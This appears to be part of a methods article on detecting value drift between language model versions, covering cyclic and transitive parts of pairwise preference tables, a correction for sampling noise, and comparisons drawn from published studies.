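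The researcher first fits the mixture to each version separately, with the same items, settings and maximum number of components. Components are numbered arbitrarily, so component 1 in the old version may correspond to component 3 in the new one. To match them, the researcher calculates the rank correlation between every old and every new component, then chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. With five components there are only 120 pairings to check. For larger numbers, the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing quickly. Chawla and colleagues use it to match components across repeated runs of one fit.

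Matching components by weight, largest to largest, is unsuitable for comparing versions because an update may change the weights. If two components traded places in size, each would be paired with the wrong partner, and both orderings would appear to have changed when neither had. Matching by weight would be simpler, and the researchers used it to score their simulations.

Once the components are matched, the rank correlation within each pair shows whether an ordering has changed, and the difference in weight shows whether the model uses it more or less often. If a new component resembles no old one, the researcher should report it as new rather than force a match.

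In the invented example's table of four orderings, updates 2 and 3 contain the same orderings. From update 2 to update 3, the weight of the ordering honesty, care, autonomy falls from 55% to 25%, and two other orderings gain 15 points each. This change in weights alone reverses the majority preference on all three pairs. With only three or four values, these weights are one solution among many, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but can't be used to infer what the versions have in common.

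Fits also differ from run to run, so the researcher needs a second run of the baseline here, as with the Kemeny distance. A change after an update counts only if it is larger than the difference between the two baseline fits. The published intervals for the number of components are too narrow for this purpose. DeepSeek-R1's interval, for example, is 4.86 to 4.91, which covers only the uncertainty within one fit to one set of answers.

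A joint fit, which gives both versions the same scores and lets only the weights differ, tests more directly whether only the weights have changed. If it predicts hidden pairs as well as two separate fits do, there is no evidence that the orderings themselves changed.

### Orderings that depend on the task

Researchers can't observe which fitted component produced a given answer. But when the ordering depends on the task the model is doing, they can control the task and see the effect directly. Trhlik and colleagues did this with five models and over 1.2 million choices. They placed each choice inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or asked it without any task, which they call the neutral context. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering.

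In one experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, receiving money or gaining computing power for AI. Their orderings were very similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But in the average model, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The share was lowest for Llama 3.1 8B, at 44%, and highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Qwen3 model, at 70%. The outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above six of these seven outcomes in the school essay, two in the vlog script and none in the other three contexts.

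The contexts also changed how much one outcome was worth relative to another. Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities in each of the five contexts and calculated the ratio of utilities for every pair of outcomes. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. This figure overstates the typical change because it compares the two extremes, which noise pushes further apart. Between two contexts, the ratio typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

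These results fit the idea that a model has several orderings, and they show that just changing the type of document can bring out different ones. They don't show that pooling contexts causes the cycles in other studies. Trhlik and colleagues fitted one set of utilities per context and did not test whether cycles disappear when the context is fixed. They released the individual choices, so other researchers could check the triangle condition within each context.

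A simple mixture does not easily explain the results for the neutral prompt. If that prompt drew on the same orderings as the four tasks, its win rates should lie between theirs, but the neutral context was the second most distinctive, after the Reddit post. In a separate experiment that ranked countries, all five models favoured richer countries more in the neutral context than they did on average. The neutral prompt may bring out orderings that none of the four tasks does, or the model may treat it as another kind of task. In either case, an update that leaves the neutral answers unchanged may still have changed the model's choices in news articles or essays, so a comparison of versions should include the contexts in which people will use the model.

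## Is a change in the cyclic share a sign of drift?

A developer who releases several updates a year would like a single number that shows when a model's values have changed. Scores and rankings are the usual choice, but they do not detect the change in update 1, while the cyclic share does. However, the share is misleading for the other two updates, and its measured value depends on how many choices the researcher collected.

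### What the share catches

The scores alone would show no change in update 1, although honesty has lost its majority over autonomy. The cyclic share rises from 3.6% to 48%.

Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) prove in *The Network HHD* that, when competitors' results depend on their traits, competition becomes more cyclic as a competitor's performance against one opponent becomes a worse guide to its performance against another. For a language model, a larger cyclic part means that the weight it gives honesty, for example, depends more on which value honesty is compared with. A published list of priorities can't express this dependence.

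The cyclic share is calculated from the win rates, so it can't change unless at least one win rate does. If the true shares of two versions differ, their preferences differ too, which is drift by definition. But researchers see only measured shares. Very different changes in preferences can also move the share by the same amount or leave it unchanged.

### Where the share misleads

Update 2 raises the cyclic share to 13% only because its preferences became weaker while the loops stayed the same. The preferences did drift, but a developer who took the higher share as evidence of new loops would look for the wrong problem.

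Update 3 reverses all six preferences but has the same cyclic share as the baseline, 3.6%, because a margin of −0.6 has the same square as a margin of 0.6.

The cyclic share can stay the same even when the loops change. Suppose a further update kept update 1's scores but reversed all three preferences in its loop, so that care beat honesty 65% of the time, autonomy beat care 65% of the time, and honesty beat autonomy 95% of the time. The cyclic share would still be 48%, and there would still be one circular triad.

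### Share or absolute size

One remedy is to report the size of the cyclic part without dividing it by the total. Strang and colleagues measure intransitivity this way, using the square root of the cyclic size calculated on log-odds. This equals the distance from the table to the nearest table that scores alone could produce. In the example, the cyclic size correctly singles out update 1, where it is 0.75, compared with 0.03 in the other three versions. On log-odds, the cyclic size also stays about the same from the baseline to update 2 (0.14 and 0.12).

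The cyclic size grows when a model becomes more decisive, a problem the cyclic share largely avoids. Suppose the baseline answers with a single letter and the researcher halves the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. This doubles the log-odds of every choice, so a 65% win rate becomes 78% and an 80% win rate becomes 94%. The cyclic size of the margins rises from 0.03 to 0.12, although the model favours the same values in the same order. When both measures are computed from log-odds, the size quadruples and the share doesn't change.

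The extreme case is a model that follows a ranking of four values without exception. It has no circular triads, but its cyclic size on margins is 1.0, larger than update 1's, because margins can't exceed 1.

The cyclic share is useful for describing each version, but it is a poor sign of drift. The cyclic change between two versions is a better measure. It is 0.48 for update 1 and zero for updates 2 and 3. Between update 1 and its reversed loop it would be 3.0, although the share and the size are the same in both. A report should also give the transitive change, since a model that only became more decisive will mostly change in its transitive part. In the temperature example, the transitive change is 0.34 and the cyclic change is 0.04.

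### The noise floor

All these figures are calculated as if the win rates in the example were exact. Real win rates contain sampling error, and squaring the margins turns that error into a bias.

If the true margin of a pair is m, the measured margin after n choices has a variance of (1 − m²)/n. The square of a noisy number is too large on average by exactly its variance, so sampling error adds Σ(1 − m²)/n to the squared size of the whole table. The errors in different pairs are independent, so they follow neither a ranking nor a loop, and they divide between the two parts according to the number of dimensions in each. The transitive part has a fraction 2/K of the dimensions and the cyclic part has the rest:

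average measured cyclic size = true cyclic size + (1 − 2/K) Σ (1 − m²)/n.

In the baseline, the squared margins add up to 0.83, so with 100 choices per pair, noise adds (6 − 0.83)/100 = 0.052 to that sum. Half of this, 0.026, goes to the cyclic part. The measured cyclic share is then about (0.030 + 0.026)/(0.83 + 0.052), or 6%, compared with 3.6% without noise. With 20 choices per pair, it is about 15%.

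| Average measured cyclic share (approximate) | Exact | 500 choices per pair | 100 choices | 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and update 3 | 3.6% | 4% | 6% | 15% |
| Update 1 | 48% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Update 2 | 13% | 15% | 20% | 34% |

A researcher who tested the baseline with 100 choices per pair and a new version with 20 would see the cyclic share more than double even if the two versions were identical. Update 1's share barely changes with the number of choices because its true share is close to the 50% that pure noise produces with four values.

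A model that flips a coin for every choice has no preferences, so its measured preferences are all noise. With K values, their cyclic share averages 1 − 2/K, which is 50% for four values and 96% for 50 values. Single runs can be far from this average. With four values, 95% of runs would give a share between 6% and 94%. An update that made a model indifferent between its values could therefore look like one that made its preferences strongly cyclic.

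Sampling noise inflates the measured cyclic share more when there are more values. For 50 values whose margins are typically 0.3 (win rates of 65%) and come entirely from scores, the true cyclic share is near zero, but the measured share would be about 9% with 100 choices per pair and 32% with 20. Strang and colleagues warn that researchers can easily mistake uncertainty in data for intransitivity.

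### Correcting the estimate

Since the average size of the noise is known, the researcher can subtract it:

corrected cyclic size = measured cyclic size − (1 − 2/K) Σ (1 − m²)/(n − 1),

where m is now the measured margin. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes up for using measured margins in place of the true ones. The same formula with 2/K in place of 1 − 2/K corrects the transitive part. A corrected size can come out negative, which means that the data contain no more loops than noise would produce.

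If the win rates in the example are measurements from 100 choices per pair, the correction changes the picture for update 2:

| | Baseline | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cyclic size | 0.030 | 0.750 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Corrected cyclic size | 0.004 | 0.728 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Measured share | 3.6% | 48% | 13% | 3.6% |
| Corrected share | 0.5% | 48% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

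Correcting for noise removes the rise from 3.6% to 13%, because noise alone could explain nearly all of the cyclic part in both versions. For a change between versions, the correction subtracts the noise of both tables, which lowers update 1's cyclic change from 0.48 to 0.43 and update 2's transitive change from 0.20 to 0.14.

The correction removes the average noise, but the noise in a single run can be above or below that average. To get an interval, the researcher can use the same bootstrap as for the Kemeny distance and calculate the corrected cyclic size of each resample. The bootstrap treats the measured table as the truth, so the error in each resample is its corrected size minus the measured table's uncorrected size. Subtracting the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of these errors from the corrected estimate gives the lower and upper limits. For update 1, the interval runs from about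 0.45 to 1.0. For the baseline and update 2, it runs from below zero, which the researcher reports as zero, to about 0.05.

Using the percentiles of the resampled values directly as the interval would count the noise twice, as it would for the win-rate distance. The interval is also unreliable when the cyclic part is close to zero, so a test is better in that case.

The chi-squared sum for the difference between two versions also splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, which can be tested separately. The researcher fits one change in score per value to the differences in margins, weighting each pair by the inverse of its variance. The part of the sum that the fit explains tests the transitive change, and the remainder tests the cyclic change. With four values, each test has three degrees of freedom and a critical value of 7.8. For update 1, about 30.5 of the total of 31.0 is cyclic.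 For update 2, all 11.7 is transitive, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

The test on all six pairs together gave a p-value of 0.07 for update 2, because half of the test's degrees of freedom belong to loops that did not change. Running two tests raises the chance of a false alarm, but update 2 also exceeds the stricter critical value of 9.3 that allows for this.

Reading answer probabilities from the model's first output token, as Wasson and colleagues did, removes the noise floor. This works only if the provider reveals those probabilities, which ruled out Anthropic's Claude, and the model answers without reasoning first. It also doesn't remove the differences between wordings, which usually make the noise in a pooled table larger than the formula predicts.

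### A model that estimates the cyclic part with its uncertainty

Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, build the uncertainty into the model itself. They add a cyclic term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds(i over j) = s_i − s_j + c_ij,

where the terms c_ij add up to zero for each item, so they contain only loops. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. The prior on the cyclic part is a horseshoe prior, which pulls most loops close to zero but lets a loop with strong evidence keep nearly its full size. The software then draws thousands of complete tables that fit both the data and the prior.

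Each draw has its own cyclic share, so the draws give an estimate of the share and an interval around it. The researcher can also count how many draws satisfy weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity. These counts directly estimate the probability that the model has a ranking at all, whereas the deficit test gives only a p-value.

Okahara and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten items and 20 comparisons per pair. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time for the log-odds and 92% for the cyclic part. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model's intervals for the log-odds contained the true value only 36% of the time. An earlier Bayesian method for intransitive data reached 67% but took over ten minutes per run, compared with about a second for the new method.

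These results are less informative about small cyclic shares. The researchers simulated data from the same family of models they then fitted, and loops made up a large part of the preferences in all the main simulations, whereas comparing versions would often require distinguishing a share of 1% from one of 5%. The reported coverage is also for individual pairs, not for the cyclic share.

Two animal datasets show how the model's output depends on the amount of data. For 10,693 fights among ten canaries in 1936 and 1937, the average estimate of the cyclic share was 43%, and every draw from the model contained a cycle. For 503 encounters among nine guanacos, the model gave a 63% probability that weak stochastic transitivity holds, so the data don't settle whether the group has a ranking.

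The model can also include measured features of each pair and estimate how much of the cyclic part they explain. For the canaries, Okahara and colleagues included the sex of each bird and whether the two were mates, since males usually dominated but females often dominated their own partners. These features explained 82% of the transitive part and 34% of the cyclic part. In a study of values where every pair has its own scenario, a researcher could include the difference in stakes between the two options and estimate how much of the cyclic part comes from the scenarios.

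The method can only extrapolate log-odds for pairs that nobody compared. The number of cyclic parameters grows with the square of the number of items, from 1,176 for 50 values to 124,251 for 500 outcomes, and computing time grows much faster still. Versions also still need equal sampling, because the prior pulls loops harder towards zero when there are fewer choices. A thinly sampled version would therefore tend to look less cyclic, which is the opposite of the bias in the raw share.

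### Other reasons the cyclic part can change

Even a cyclic change well above the noise may not come from a change in values.

Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became rarer as models became more capable, so a newer model may have fewer cycles because it understands the questions better. Factual comparisons, such as which of two cities is larger, can serve as a control. If the cyclic share falls by a similar amount on value and factual comparisons, capability is the simplest explanation. If it changes only on value comparisons, the cause is probably how the model handles those values.

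Developers can also train against cycles directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a training objective with a cycle term, which penalizes the model when its log-odds for A over B and B over C don't add up to its log-odds for A over C. The difference is the curl of the triad. A model trained this way could have a small cyclic share whatever its priorities are, so a low share would be weak evidence that those priorities had stayed the same.

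Changing the prompt can change whether a model's preferences contain cycles. In the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues studied, reversing the presentation order changed whether the majority preferences were transitive in eight of 30 sets. It changed the ranking or the triads that violated transitivity in 26 of the 30. Trhlik and colleagues list prompt language, response format and answer options among the incidental features that shifted results in earlier questionnaire studies.

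The cyclic share also depends on the number of wordings. Loops that point in opposite directions cancel in a pooled table, so the share may fall if a developer adds wordings between two tests. But averaging doesn't always remove cycles. When Wasson and colleagues averaged Llama 4 Maverick's 12 tables, 11 of the 35 triads still violated transitivity, compared with an average of about nine for random choices.

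Refusals can hide a loop by removing one of its pairs. If update 1 declined every choice between honesty and autonomy, its cyclic share would fall from 48% to 16%, because that pair closes the loop. Comparing both versions only on the pairs that both answered corrects for this. On those five pairs, the baseline's share is 1.4%, so the increase to 16% is still visible.

Filling in the baseline's missing pair is worse than leaving it out. If the researcher replaced it with a coin toss and counted the result as a unanimous win, the cyclic share would be 8% or 65%, depending on the toss. Strang and colleagues prove that filling in missing data by random sampling overestimates intransitivity in general. They also show that the expected cyclic part grows with the number of pairs that can be compared. For 50 values, coin flips produce a cyclic share of 84% when the researcher compares 300 pairs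 and 96% when the researcher compares all 1,225.

A provider may switch versions while the test is running. Suppose a researcher measures five pairs on the baseline, and the provider replaces it with update 3 before the researcher tests honesty against autonomy. In the resulting table, honesty beats care and care beats autonomy, each 65% of the time, but autonomy beats honesty 75% of the time. Neither version has a cycle, but the table does, and its cyclic share of 52% would be a sign of drift only by accident.

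Singh and Davidov's definition of cyclic structure excludes loops that arise because scores vary over time, since such variation doesn't make a fixed set of preferences cyclic. The canary data may have the same problem, because dominance between males and females could reverse in the breeding season and the analysis pooled nine months of fights. If a model changes partway through testing, asking about the pairs in random order spreads the change over the whole table, which then shows a blend of the two versions instead of a false loop.

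### Two generations of Gemma and Qwen

Chawla and colleagues come closest to a real comparison of versions, since their seven models include two generations each of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. They don't divide their measure, the excess deficit, by the overall strength of the preferences, so it resembles the cyclic size more than the cyclic share.

| Median excess deficit (points) | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3.6 35B |
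|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway-car dilemmas | 8.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 8.6 |
| Jokes | 2.8 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| City populations | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| Isotope half-lives | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.5 | – |

On the runaway-car dilemmas, the excess fell by more than half from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 but more than doubled from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.6. A second statistic, based on the products of the win rates around each triad, fell from 8.1 to 3.1 points for Gemma and rose from 2.4 to 8.1 for Qwen. Those products are equal in both directions when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

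Gemma's excess fell on all four tasks, which fits a general gain in capability. Qwen's excess almost vanished on city populations and halved on jokes, so a decline in ability is unlikely to explain its rise on the dilemmas. Qwen 3.6 probably handles moral choices differently from the other Qwen model, but the number of orderings in the fitted mixtures does not explain the difference, since it is about 2.8 for both.

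The Gemma result is the stronger evidence against using cycles to detect drift. The two models' overall rankings on the dilemmas have a correlation of only 0.06, so the priorities changed almost completely, yet a monitor that tracked only increases in intransitivity would have recorded an improvement.

Neither pair isolates the effect of an update. Gemma grew from 12 to 31 billion parameters and Qwen from 14 to 35 billion, so generation and size changed together. Qwen 3.6 also has a different design, in which only about 3 billion of its parameters are active at a time. One model of each generation per family isn't enough to separate the effects of generation and size.

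### Following one model through training

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, avoids the size problem. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) did this for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but it measured stances instead of choices between values. The study collected five answers to each of 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

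Bhatia and colleagues define drift magnitude as the change in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints. Drift time is the fraction of training before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and the probability came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Later training on a standard set of human preferences usually moved the stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the preference data, in which the preferred and rejected responses express nearly the same values.

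This method can detect a model becoming more neutral or more supportive on a topic, but it never asks the model to choose between two values, so it produces no pairwise table in which to find cycles or measure a cyclic share. It might miss the change in Update 1 if the model still spoke in favour of honesty, care and autonomy when asked about each separately.

No published study appears to follow preference cycles across successive versions of one model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares how readily 85 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B give in to the user, and the same checkpoints could be used to study cycles. Since OLMo 3 7B clearly violates strong transitivity, putting the same forced choices to each checkpoint would show when the violations appear and whether the scores change at the same time.

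### Reading the indicators together

Until such studies exist, thresholds for the cyclic share have no empirical basis, and a researcher has to interpret the share together with the two kinds of change. In the table below, a part counts as changed if its change is larger than the noise floor. Both versions have the same items, pairs and number of choices unless noted. Each example compares a version with the baseline unless it names two versions, and the win rates are invented and treated as exact.

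| Transitive part | Cyclic part | Cyclic share | Most likely reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Same | No drift detected | Baseline tested twice |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Higher or lower | Noise, unequal sample sizes or missing pairs | Baseline with 100 choices per pair, then with 20 |
| Changed | Unchanged | Higher | Preferences became weaker around the same loops | Update 2 |
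| Changed | Unchanged | Same | Values changed places at similar strength; the Kemeny distance shows how many pairs reversed | Update 3 |
| Changed | Unchanged | Lower | Preferences became stronger around the same loops | Update 2 to baseline |
| Unchanged | Changed | Higher | New or stronger loops, which the scores miss; circular triads show whether a ranking still exists | Update 1 |
| Unchanged | Changed | Same | Loops reversed direction or moved to other values | Update 1 to its reversed loop |
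| Unchanged | Changed | Lower | Loops weakened; check capability, wording and training for consistency | Update 1 to baseline |
| Changed | Changed | Same | The model became more or less decisive, or the temperature changed; check on log-odds | Baseline at half the temperature |
| Changed | Changed | Higher or lower | Both the scores and the loops moved; examine individual pairs | Update 1 to update 2 |
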